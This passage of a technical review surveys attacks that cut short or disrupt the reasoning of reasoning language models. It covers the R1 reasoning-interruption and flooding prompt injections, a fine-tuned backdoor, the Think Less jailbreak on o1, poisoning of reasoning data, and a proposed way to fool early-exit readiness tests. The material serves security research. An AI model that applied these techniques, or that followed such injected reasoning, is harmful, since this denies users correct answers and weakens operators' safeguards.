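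The paper's best demonstration had the opposite effect: a function name made of one repeated word sent a larger DeepSeek model, with 8 billion weights, into an endless loop for three different requests. Finding a repeated word takes no elaborate search, since a model that has begun to repeat itself is likely to continue. The search may have failed to produce a stop token because nothing similar leads naturally to one.

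If someone found an efficient way to compute these names, attackers would have some control over where the reasoning stops. The model would stop when it first mentioned the function, possibly before examining what the function does. Li and colleagues did not measure how much such a stop would lower accuracy, and list the question as open.

### Closed models and newer models

Breaking of Thought requires the attacker to know which markers the target uses, so Zhu and colleagues say it cannot currently work on closed models such as OpenAI's o1. The backdoor also requires fine-tuning the target, which developers of closed reasoning models did not let customers do in early 2025.

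At least six of the eight open models tested (the four DeepSeek-R1 models, QwQ and Marco-o1) are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, so a weakness they all share could come partly from that common origin. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, and open models have changed since.

Evidence from 2026 models is indirect because it comes from an attack meant to make agents follow a malicious instruction, not to stop them reasoning. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) inserted text that imitates a model's own thinking into the input of agents built on GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M2.5 and other large open models. Whether thinking markers around the text helped the attack depended on the model, so a success rate measured on DeepSeek-R1 does not reliably predict how a newer model would react to an empty thinking block.

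Models with an official setting for turning reasoning off, such as Qwen3, should answer without reasoning when given an empty thinking block, because their developers trained them to. That training may also have improved their direct answers, in which case an attacker would gain less by forcing one.

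## Does inserting a stop marker really end the reasoning?

Operators often insert the end-of-thinking token partway through the reasoning to save time and money. This doesn't always end the reasoning, because some models continue it in the answer. Experiments on this failure show roughly how much the removed reasoning helped, and so how much an attacker could gain by removing it.

### Choosing when to stop

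Reasoning models often keep working after they have found the answer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens on problems from AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, but could typically give the correct answer after 830. The extra work can also lead to a wrong answer. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* that a model answered some questions correctly only when they stopped it early.

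An early-exit method therefore needs a test of whether the model is ready to answer. Yang and colleagues' method, DEER, tests the model's confidence. When the model writes "Wait", which often opens a new line of thought, the software replaces the word with a request for the final answer. It then takes the highest token probability at each of the n positions in this trial answer and computes their geometric mean:

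C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

If C is above 0.95, the software ends the reasoning and the model writes its real answer. Otherwise, the software deletes the trial answer and the model keeps reasoning. If a trial answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, C is about 0.94 and the reasoning continues. If the second probability were 0.95, C would be about 0.97 and the reasoning would end.

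With DeepSeek-R1-14B on MATH-500, DEER ended 88 percent of its reasoning chains early, and 93 percent of the resulting answers were correct. Output shrank by a third, and overall accuracy rose from 88.6 to 89.6 percent.

DynaSoR, the method of Fu and colleagues, tests consistency instead. The software asks for an answer at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, and deletes the exchange each time. It stops the reasoning once enough of the recent answers match the latest one, ignoring any that contain a word of doubt such as "hmm". Fu and colleagues report that this saves up to 50 percent of the computation with no loss of accuracy. They also note that answers stop changing whether or not they are correct. Mo and colleagues saw a model give the same wrong answer ten times in a row, and it would probably have passed this test.

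### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Koh and colleagues tested both methods on four models, using 2,087 questions from five benchmarks. They set DynaSoR to request an answer every 256 tokens and to stop after three matching answers in a row. At the chosen stopping point, the software inserted an end-of-thinking token. If the model wrote another one during its answer, the researchers took this as a sign that the first had not ended the reasoning. They call this *spurious CoT termination* (CoT stands for chain of thought).

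The table shows how often a second marker appeared, averaged over the five benchmarks. "Early exits" are the questions on which the method stopped the reasoning. On the rest, the model either finished reasoning by itself or reached a length limit, where the software also inserts a marker.

| Model | DEER, all questions | DEER, early exits | DynaSoR, all questions | DynaSoR, early exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
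| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 2.2% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 16.3% | 22.1% | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 45.6% | 22.8% | 24.7% |

No model wrote a second stop marker after ending its reasoning on its own. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since the two with 14 billion weights had very different results. Koh and colleagues suggest that training may matter.

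Second stop markers were more common when the early exit removed more of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-14B with DEER on MATH-500, they were rare when the exit removed less than 20 percent of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40 percent of cases when it removed more than 90 percent.

The text before the second marker looks like reasoning. It contains nearly all the uses of "Wait", and the text after the marker typically contains none. In 168 early exits with DeepSeek-R1-14B, the length of the text before the second marker had a correlation of 0.67 with the amount of reasoning that DEER had removed. The model seems to have done roughly the reasoning it would have done without the early exit.

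This defeats much of the purpose of stopping early. DEER cut DeepSeek-R1-14B's reasoning from an average of 4,156 tokens to 3,262, but the answers grew from 547 tokens to 1,252, so total output fell by only 4 percent. (Part of the growth may come from the experiment itself, which allowed longer answers after an early exit than in the uninterrupted runs.)

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited early-exit methods on five reasoning models and found the same kind of continuation. It also found that some correct answers had weaker supporting reasoning after an early stop. A user who checks such an answer by reading the reasoning may find that the reasoning no longer justifies it.

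### Making the marker take hold

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model attends too little to an inserted marker while writing the answer. To test this, they added a constant, α, to the marker's attention score at every step of the answer. Attention scores go through a softmax, so this multiplies the odds of attending to the marker by exp(α). With α at 4, a marker that would have received 1 percent of the attention receives about 36 percent.

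They kept the shortened reasoning unchanged and regenerated only the answers. For DeepSeek-R1-14B with DEER, α = 4 reduced the rate of second markers from 16.3 to 3.8 percent and the average answer length from 1,252 to 667 tokens. Applying the same change to the opening marker, or to the token ten places before the inserted marker, had no clear effect, and applying it to the token directly before the inserted marker made the problem worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing the inserted marker specifically, not from disturbing attention in general.

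Average accuracy over all questions rose from 73.3 to 75.1 percent. But among the 178 questions where the model had originally written a second marker, accuracy fell on three of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Affected questions | Accuracy, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 4 | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9% | 79.8% | −12 |
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% | 68.2% | −7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 18 | 77.8% | 72.2% | −1 |
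| AMC 2023 | 9 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

Koh and colleagues conclude that the continued reasoning partly made up for the reasoning cut by the early exit, so the loss came mostly from badly chosen exit points. Second markers were indeed more common when the trial answer at the exit point was wrong. On MATH-500, QwQ wrote one in 77 percent of those cases.

So the removed reasoning was useful, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of how useful. The total loss was 20 correct answers, and the AMC and AIME groups are too small to show much. The model still answered correctly on about four in five of the MATH-500 problems where the marker stopped its reasoning.

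The comparison may also exaggerate the loss, because a question counts as affected only if the model produced a second marker. In 41 other outputs from the same model, the answer contained "Wait" but hit the length limit before a second marker appeared. These failed continuations count as unaffected, so the affected group overrepresents successful continuations. Shorter answers may have made some of the 41 correct, which would help explain why accuracy on the unaffected MATH-500 questions rose from 86.3 to 89.5 percent.

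The attention change worked less well on QwQ. Even with α = 4, QwQ wrote a second marker on 57 percent of the affected MATH-500 problems. It also wrote one on 60 percent of questions when it started from an empty reasoning block, so Koh and colleagues think it learned this behavior in training.

Simpler changes worked nearly as well on DeepSeek-R1-14B. Inserting the marker twice reduced the rate to 4.4 percent, and adding a sentence before it to announce the final answer reduced it to 0.1 percent. Neither change lowered average accuracy. Forbidding the model to write a second marker was worse than doing nothing. Answers grew to an average of 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4 percent, apparently because the model could not cleanly end the reasoning it had resumed.

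In an attack through the input, the model generates the marker itself. Models in this experiment never wrote a second marker after one they had generated, but no attack was pushing them to stop. It is unknown whether a marker that an attacker induces ends the reasoning as firmly. If it doesn't, the model could recover some of the lost accuracy by reasoning in its answer.

### A second model as the judge

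Zhu and colleagues' tool, Monitoring of Thought, uses a separate model to decide when reasoning should stop. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first judges whether the question needs any reasoning. If it does, GPT-4o-mini checks the reasoning every 200 tokens, and the tool inserts the end-of-thinking token once GPT-4o-mini judges the reasoning sufficient.

On four DeepSeek-R1 models, this cut token use by 55 to 74 percent on MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 15 percent of its normal value, but the largest gain, for the smallest model on AIME, amounts to one or two problems. The monitor also uses computation, and Zhu and colleagues put the overall saving per question at about half.

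These results look better than those of Koh and colleagues, who found that DEER lowered the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-14B from 76.9 to 73.3 percent. However, the two studies used different benchmarks and different ways of deciding when to stop. GPT-4o-mini can probably solve some of the problems itself, which would help it recognise a correct result in the reasoning, whereas DEER depends on the confidence of the model it is stopping. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the models kept reasoning after the inserted marker, but savings this large suggest that long continuations were uncommon.

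The same tool can stop reasoning that becomes dangerous. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, it raised the smallest model's refusal rate from 31 to 85 percent. Here the operator stops the reasoning because of its content, whether or not an answer is ready.

### A ready answer and a forced one

*ESTAR* (2026), another early-exit method, comes with a useful definition. Let Aₜ be the answer a model gives when the software stops it after t tokens, and let A_ℓ be its answer after the whole chain of ℓ tokens. A stop at t is safe if

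Aₜ = A_ℓ

An operator wants the earliest safe stop, which is the earliest one that preserves the full chain's answer, A_ℓ, even if that answer is wrong. The operator doesn't have A_ℓ while the model is still running, so he uses confidence, consistency or a monitor to estimate whether a stop is safe. An attacker who wants to change the answer has to cause an unsafe stop.

Results from Yang and colleagues show how much the choice of moment matters. They ran Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024 in three ways:

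| Method | Accuracy | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 70.0% | 10,859 |
| DEER | 76.7% | 7,619 |
| No reasoning phase | 26.7% | 7,337 |

The last two rows have almost the same output length, but accuracy differs by 50 points. With no reasoning phase, the model evidently did a lot of work in the answer, and it didn't make up for the loss. (A few very long outputs could account for much of that average.)

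When Liu and Wang raised the stop token's logit without checking whether the model was ready to answer, its AIME score fell by 30 points. An attack that makes the stop token more likely at every step doesn't check this either, so the good results of DEER and Monitoring of Thought, which stop the model only after such a check, offer little reassurance about attacks.

### Could an attacker fool the readiness test?

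Early exit gives attackers another method. If they can make the model appear ready to answer, the operator's own software will insert the stop token, so they don't have to make the model likely to generate it.

Published attacks on stopping decisions seem to aim only to increase computation. *LoopTrap* (2026) describes ten ways to keep an AI agent running by distorting its judgement of whether it has finished a task. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that answers the same question several times under a known stopping rule. The provider can report more answers than it needed and still appear to follow the rule. The attacks reviewed in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also prolong reasoning. Judging by the published work, an attack that makes a readiness test end the reasoning too soon would be new.

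Against DEER, the attacker could use the same search methods as for stop tokens, but maximise log C at the first "Wait" instead of log P(stop), where C is the model's confidence in its trial answer. Any wrong answer would work if the model were confident enough in it.

Models already tend towards this error without an attacker. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, note that reasoning models often remain highly confident when their reasoning is wrong, and *TERMINATOR* (2026) warns that stopping on confidence risks premature conclusions. Because the Qwen3 models are so overconfident, DEER also requires them to produce the end-of-thinking token themselves after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that this requirement alone gave higher accuracy on MATH-500 than confidence alone. But it makes the decision depend on the stop token again, and an attacker may be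 able to make that token more likely.

DynaSoR would limit how early the attacker could force a stop. With Koh and colleagues' settings, three matching answers take at least 768 tokens of reasoning, and the attack would have to keep the model on the same wrong answer throughout. If the interval between answers were 64 tokens, three answers would take only 192.

SABER, Cheng and colleagues' method, would probably be harder to fool. At each "Wait", it collects several trial answers normally and several more after a sentence saying that the earlier reasoning was wrong. It then scores how well the two groups agree and how similar the model's confidence is in each.

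In the pens example, each group might contain four trial answers. If the ordinary request yields 24 euros every time, while the misleading sentence yields 24 three times and 27 once, the overlap is three answers out of a combined five, a score of 0.6. If average confidence is 0.98 in one group and 0.90 in the other, the second score is exp(−3 × 0.08), or about 0.79. With equal weights, the total is 0.69, which is below the threshold of 0.9 or 0.95, so the reasoning continues.

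On three models, SABER saved 30 to 40 percent of the tokens, and average accuracy was slightly higher than with full reasoning. Cheng and colleagues designed SABER for efficiency, and it always uses the same misleading sentence. An attacker who knew that sentence could include both groups of answers in the attack's objective and search for an input that keeps the model confident in a wrong answer either way.

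*LYNX* (2025) decides when to stop reasoning with a classifier that reads the model's internal state, and it uses a technique called conformal prediction to give a statistical guarantee for those decisions. In its standard form, the technique assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, but attackers design their inputs to be different.

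## Can an interrupted model return no answer at all?

DeepSeek-R1 can write a full chain of thought and then return an empty answer. Researchers noticed this in March 2025, when they altered digits in R1's calculations on word problems and fed the reasoning back to the model. They called the fault "thinking stopped". Yu Cui, who led that work, was also the first author of two later papers. The April paper turned the fault into an attack and suggested a cause, which the May paper concluded was wrong.

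### From a fault to an attack

In a *prompt injection attack*, the attacker adds text to what an application sends to a language model, so that the model does something other than what the application asked. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (Cui, Cai and Wang, 2025) defines a version called the *reasoning interruption attack*, which succeeds when the application gets no final answer, whether or not that answer would have been right.

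This black-box attack uses a chain of thought that R1 itself wrote. The researchers gave R1 an arithmetic problem with random numbers, copied its reasoning and sent that back as a new prompt. They kept the text if R1 returned an empty answer, and otherwise tried new numbers. They needed 125 attempts to collect 100 texts, 25 for each of the four arithmetic operations.

The March experiments used word problems, whose reasoning could exceed 5,000 tokens. Texts that long are expensive to send and easy to detect. The new addition and subtraction texts averaged about 2,800 and 2,600 tokens, but the multiplication and division texts averaged about 5,600 and 6,900, so switching to plain arithmetic didn't always save tokens.

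The researchers then had another language model shorten each text. It followed a hand-made example that kept the self-checking and the statements of results but dropped redundant calculation. DeepSeek-V3 shortened the texts to about 60 percent of their original length on average.

Cui and colleagues tried each text three times. The shortened subtraction texts produced an empty answer 65.3 percent of the time, much more often than the original texts did, and the researchers could not explain the increase. Shortening made the attack much less successful for multiplication and division. The table compares four models that shortened the multiplication texts.

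| Model that shortened the texts | Length that remained | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 30.7% |
| o3-mini | 79.0% | 44.0% |
| Moonshot-v1-32k | 84.0% | 49.3% |

The two models that removed the least text preserved the most of the effect. (Moonshot often cut too much, so the researchers discarded those versions and kept many of the originals.)

These tests sent R1 the attack text alone, without a user's request before it. Cui and colleagues argued that the request would hardly matter because the attack text is so much longer. But in the May paper, an attack text cut by hand to 723 tokens worked reliably by itself and failed when an ordinary request came first. The April success rates may therefore overstate how well the attack would work in a real application, at least for the shorter texts.

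### The first explanation

DeepSeek's programming interface lets a developer write the beginning of the model's output and have the model continue from there. Cui and colleagues put the attack text there and left the prompt empty. When R1 did answer, it often wrote more reasoning, then the end-of-thinking token, then a normal answer. When they put the attack text in both the prompt and the beginning of the output, the addition and subtraction texts produced an empty answer every time.

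Because the end-of-thinking token appeared so often, the researchers speculated that the attack text made R1 produce it too soon. R1 would then write its answer in the part of the reply meant for reasoning and have nothing left to write as the final answer.

### Three tests of that explanation

Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, broke this explanation into three questions.

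To check whether the attack text makes the end-of-thinking token come early, the researchers wrote prompts that made R1 produce it early. The visible reasoning stopped where the token should have appeared, the token itself did not show, and the rest of the reasoning appeared as the answer. If R1 wrote the token again later, it showed up in the answer as ordinary text. The researchers call this effect *reasoning token overflow* (RTO). The thinking-stopped fault instead produces a full chain of reasoning and no answer, so they concluded that the token had not come early in that fault.

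**Is the visible reasoning a misplaced answer?** At the time, DeepSeek applied its limit on output length only to the final answer. Cui and Zuo set that limit very low, and the reasoning stayed about as long as before, so they concluded that it was not answer text. This is fairly weak evidence, because a service that mislabeled the answer as reasoning might also exempt it from the limit.

**Does the end-of-thinking token trigger the answer?** Cui and Zuo took reasoning that R1 had written during successful attacks and asked R1 to continue it. R1 wrote nothing, but when they added the end-of-thinking token to the end of the reasoning, it wrote a coherent answer. This is the most direct of the three tests because only the token changed. Cui and Zuo don't say how many times they ran it.

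Their revised explanation is that the attack text somehow prevents R1 from producing the end-of-thinking token at the end of its reasoning, so R1 never moves on to the answer. Presumably R1 produces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token instead. RTO is a separate effect that occurs when the end-of-thinking token comes early.

Neither paper establishes why a chain of thought in the prompt would make R1 omit the closing token. One guess is that R1 imitates the attack text, which is reasoning without a closing token.

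On this account, the attack doesn't deprive the model of evidence stated late. In the pens example, R1 could work out that the pens cost 24 euros and still return nothing. The output ends without the end-of-thinking token, whereas the slowdown attack by Si and colleagues makes both stop tokens less likely, so the model keeps writing.

### Flooding the answer

Cui and Zuo also based a new attack on RTO. Its injected text, only 109 tokens long, leads R1 to produce the end-of-thinking token almost immediately and gives it a vague, difficult problem that takes a lot of reasoning. The reasoning spills into the answer and can fill it up to the length limit, leaving no room for a reply to the user's question.

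| | Attack from April 2025 | Attack from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of injected text | Over 2,000 tokens on average | 109 tokens |
| End-of-thinking token | Missing (revised explanation) | Almost immediate |
| Reasoning part of the reply | Full chain | Usually under 50 tokens |
| Answer part of the reply | Empty | Unrelated reasoning |
| Highest success rate reported for shortened or short text | 65.3% | 96.3% |

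The April success rate counts only empty answers, while the May rate counts all answers without the correct result, including any that R1 would have got wrong anyway. Cui and Zuo used 50 questions from each of three sets and averaged 96.3 percent under the best conditions. The attack works better when the application allows only a short answer, but it sometimes filled the whole answer even with a limit of 5,000 tokens.

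The tests covered both DeepSeek's own service and a copy of R1 on Volcano Engine, a cloud platform. The end-of-thinking token that worked on DeepSeek's service had no effect on Volcano Engine or on Tencent Yuanbao, another service that offered R1. Those two services recognised a different token, so an attacker has to know where the application gets its model.

DeepSeek's published code splits the official service's version of the token into 11 smaller tokens, so it may not have been a single vocabulary entry. Perhaps the service's software searched the output for this text and divided the reply there. That would explain why the first copy vanished and later copies stayed visible. It would also mean that R1 kept reasoning and the software moved the rest of its reasoning into the answer.

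Koh and colleagues found that models never wrote a second end-of-thinking token after ending their reasoning on their own, but R1 sometimes wrote a second one under attack. An attacker who induces the token therefore does not always end the reasoning.

### What an empty answer does to an application

DeepSeek's interface returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. An application that reads only the answer field gets an empty string after an interruption. If it was summarising a web page, the user may see a blank summary. A program that expects a number may crash or save an empty record.

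Trying again requires generating another chain of reasoning, and the second attempt may fail too. If the attack succeeded 65 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, both attempts would fail about 42 percent of the time.

The fault could also make an *agent*, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, stop before it has finished. DeepSeek's developer guide *Thinking Mode* includes a sample program that keeps calling the model until a reply contains no request to use a tool, then treats that reply as the final answer. An interrupted reply contains no such request either, so the program would stop early without an error message.

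To catch this failure, a program has to check whether both the answer and the tool request are missing. Rejecting every reply with an empty answer field would also reject some normal replies, because in the guide's example the field is sometimes empty when the model asks to use a tool.

That check takes a line or two of code and doesn't require knowing the right answer. A wrong answer caused by suppression or truncation is harder to catch because it can look like a correct one. Cui and Zuo argue that their flooding attack is harder to detect than an empty answer. A flooded reply would pass a check for missing text, but a person reading it would soon notice thousands of tokens of unrelated reasoning.

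An empty answer doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes replies from Gemini models that contained about 1,500 tokens of reasoning and no answer. The service reported success and a normal stop, so a program that checked only those signals would not have detected the failure. *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content* describes a similar problem with a small Qwen3.5 model. Both are reports from individual users, and neither has a confirmed cause.

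Long inputs may have a similar effect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and colleagues, 2025), which Cui and colleagues cite, reports that when R1 had to find facts in a long input, it sometimes wrote incoherent text and stopped before it finished reasoning. An operator who sees an occasional blank reply may therefore reasonably suspect a bug first. *Blank output of deepseek*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, recommends recording the whole response and retrying the request. The record would at least show whether the model had reasoned before it returned nothing.

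### Has DeepSeek fixed the fault?

No one appears to have published a retest on DeepSeek's newer models, so it is unclear whether they still return empty answers when interrupted. DeepSeek replaced the original R1 on its own service on 28 May 2025, according to its *Change Log* (2026). It moved to V3.1 that August, V3.2 in December and V4 in April 2026. The log lists some repairs, such as fewer stray characters and less mixing of Chinese and English, but none for empty answers. DeepSeek may have fixed the fault without announcing it, or later training may have removed it by accident.

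DeepSeek later changed the token limit that the flooding attack relied on. The old limit covered only the answer, with a default of about 4,000 tokens and a maximum of about 8,000. According to a later version of DeepSeek's guide, the limit also covers the reasoning, with a default of 32,000 tokens and a maximum of 64,000. Reasoning that spills into the answer now has more room to finish, so the model may still get to the user's question. But a slowdown attack could also leave the user with no answer if the reasoning uses up the whole limit.

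The newer models also handle old reasoning differently. In an ordinary conversation, DeepSeek ignores the reasoning from earlier replies, so the model does not read it again. But when the model uses tools, the application has to send that reasoning back with every later request. The original fault appeared when R1 read its own reasoning as a prompt. The newer interface keeps old reasoning in a separate field, which may prevent the fault, but this too seems untested.

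None of these changes reach copies of the original R1 that other companies run themselves. DeepSeek released the model's weights openly, so any copy that still uses them probably has the fault.

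## Can a model be persuaded to think less?

An attacker may be able to shorten a model's reasoning with ordinary text that persuades it that little thought is needed, since reasoning models think longer about some prompts than others. The attacker would not need to search for a special string of tokens or know which markers the model uses. The model would still end its reasoning with the usual token, but the attacker would not target that token directly.

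Zhu and colleagues found that simply telling two DeepSeek models to skip their thinking almost never worked. OpenAI researchers had more success in January 2025, when they attacked two of the company's models.

### The Think Less attack

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) mainly investigated whether a model that reasons for longer is harder to attack. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models from OpenAI. Many of the prompts contained a mathematics problem and told the model to ignore everything between two tags. The attacker could write anything between those tags and tried to make the model output 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

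The *many-shot attack* fills the part of the prompt the attacker controls with examples of the desired behaviour, because models tend to continue a pattern. On mathematics problems, for any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning.

The *Think Less* attack is meant to reduce the computation a model spends on reasoning. Human testers had found a prompt that reduced the models' thinking, and Zaremba and colleagues used it in a many-shot attack with 64 examples. They compared this with the ordinary many-shot attack at several levels of requested computation. Think Less succeeded more often, especially against o1-mini. It also shortened o1-mini's reasoning much more than o1-preview's, which probably explains why o1-preview was more resistant. They warn that another prompt might work against o1-preview too.

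The curves plot attack success against the computation the operator requests, but under this attack the model uses less than that. An operator who chose a high setting for safety would therefore get less protection than expected. Shorter reasoning may not have caused all the extra successes, because the added prompt might also have made the attacker's answer more persuasive.

The researchers checked whether their other attacks also worked by shortening the models' reasoning. Most hardly changed its length, and some increased it. An attacker can evidently defeat these models without shortening their reasoning, but when an attack does shorten it, an operator can easily notice.

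### What the extra reasoning does

To resist an attack, a model has to separate instructions from other text, identify which rules apply, and apply them to an unfamiliar case. Zaremba and colleagues claim only that longer reasoning helps with the third.

One published chain of thought shows how longer reasoning might help a model resist an attack. The problem was 66 × 53, and the attacker had supplied 22 examples that all ended in 42. The model's reasoning mentioned the examples and the rule to ignore them, then considered answering 42 anyway. It returned to the rule before starting the multiplication. If the reasoning had stopped before that return, the model might well have answered 42. This resembles the argument about late-stated evidence, except that here the answer depends on a late return to a rule.

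In another test from the same paper, 40 people tried to make o1-preview produce forbidden content, such as extremist material, without knowing which of five computation levels the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each one at the other four.

| Computation level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
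| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attack took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Levels 2, 3 and 4 barely differed, and each average comes from only 20 successes, so the figures don't establish a steady improvement.

Another weakness of the test with prompts from other levels is that its success rates may exaggerate the benefit of extra computation. The prompts tried on level 1 had all beaten a higher level, while those tried on level 5 had all beaten a lower one. If prompts that beat a higher level are stronger, level 1 was tested with stronger prompts than level 5.

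### Different attacks, different results

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, came close to measuring how truncation affects a model's security. They used *budget forcing*, in which software ends the reasoning after a set number of tokens and asks for the final answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning sooner, the software adds "Wait" to keep it going. They tested 12 open models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The table gives the approximate share of attacks that each of three models resisted.

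| Attack and what counts as a failure | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in data; the answer follows it | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Request for a secret in the prompt; the answer reveals it | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful request; the answer complies | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Instruction hidden in data; malicious text appears in the reasoning | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | under 20% |

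On the first two tasks, the prompt stated a rule that the model could consult while it reasoned, such as an order not to follow instructions in the data. QwQ's resistance to hidden instructions fell by more than half when its reasoning was cut to 100 tokens, with the attack otherwise unchanged. Longer reasoning didn't help with harmful requests, perhaps because they are often ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues likewise found that it helped little when the attacker could reword a harmful request until it looked innocent.

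The last row reverses the trend because every extra token is another chance to write something the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues express this as a lower bound. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token independently carries a one in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. If the attacker can read the reasoning and wants a secret from it, stopping early helps the defender. With hidden instructions, a malicious phrase in the reasoning may do no harm if the final answer ignores it.

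Several other studies found models riskier with thinking switched on than off. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, almost always succeeded more often with thinking on. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests and reports more harmful answers with thinking on for every size tested. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking made medium-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier. The two papers may disagree about medium-sized models because they used different requests or judged answers differently. Either way, an attacker who suppresses the reasoning of one of these models might be less likely to get forbidden content from it.

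Results on hidden instructions conflict as well. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) describes attacks on an agent built on the model Qwen-Flash. In nearly all scenarios, the attacks succeeded more often with thinking on. One attack's success rate rose from 33 to 66 percent in banking tasks and from 47 to 71 percent in tasks on the messaging service Slack. According to the paper, this is because thinking makes a model better at carrying out complex instructions, including the attacker's.

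Zaremba and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the right answer, the attack failed at very low computation, apparently because the model couldn't work out the attacker's instruction. With more reasoning, the success rate rose, then fell towards zero. So if the injected task is difficult, a Think Less attack could leave the model with too little reasoning to carry it out.

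*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that, with thinking off, every model tested did better at screening prompts for attacks. The thinking budget was small, 1,024 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models, so longer reasoning might have changed the result.

Even where more thinking helps on average, an unusually long chain of reasoning can be a sign that an attack has succeeded. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the typical case at the same setting. They call this *nerd sniping* and suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Another possible explanation is that hard cases lead to both longer reasoning and more failures.

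### Thinking about an altered picture

Longer reasoning gave OpenAI's models less protection against altered images. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, a version of o1 that reads images misclassified 46 percent of a set of attacked pictures, and still 39 percent with the most computation shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* by proposing that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. They predict that extra computation helps most when a model's training data resembles the attacked data.

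In one test, three versions of LLaVA-1.5 each classified 200 pictures with and without a chain of thought. Attackers had altered the pictures to fool other models. The three versions differ in *adversarial training*, which means training on deliberately altered inputs.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
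| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The two trained models gained more from reasoning, but only by 3 to 4.5 points (six to nine pictures). The evidence is stronger for InternVL 3.5, which was trained to reason at length. It gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. After that, longer reasoning clearly raised its accuracy.

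They also ran white-box attacks while repeating an instruction that told the model to trust the text over the picture. An attacker needed 25 search steps to defeat the extensively trained model with no repetitions and 63 with five. For the ordinary LLaVA, the number rose only from 6.2 to 7.4. However, this experiment lengthened the prompt rather than the reasoning, so it provides little evidence about how much harm stopping the reasoning early would do.

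If McDonald and colleagues are right, suppressing reasoning should do the most extra harm to models that already resist altered images. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this prediction, because a rationale hardly protected models that had no adversarial training. On ScienceQA, however, a rationale protected LLaVA well without such training, which does not fit. These school science questions contain information in words as well as in the picture, so the model may have had reliable information to reason from.

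### When the reasoning itself is poisoned

More thinking can't be relied on if an attacker has influenced how the model thinks. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of reasoning and planted an idea in 10 of them, leaving the questions and final answers correct. One planted idea was a product advertisement. Another was the false claim that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, a chemical property that other molecules also have.

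The advertisement appeared in about 80 percent of relevant answers however long the model reasoned. With the false concept, the model began to correct itself as the thinking budget grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and the attack's success fell by 12 percent. At 4,096 tokens and above, the error returned. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning can sometimes reinforce a planted mistake. This model would have given better answers if stopped at 2,048 tokens than if stopped at 512 or allowed to continue.

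### Who decides how long a model thinks?

An attacker who wants a model to think less has to influence whatever controls how much it thinks. In current systems this may be a setting in the developer's request, the model's own judgement, a router that chooses between models, or a switch in the prompt.

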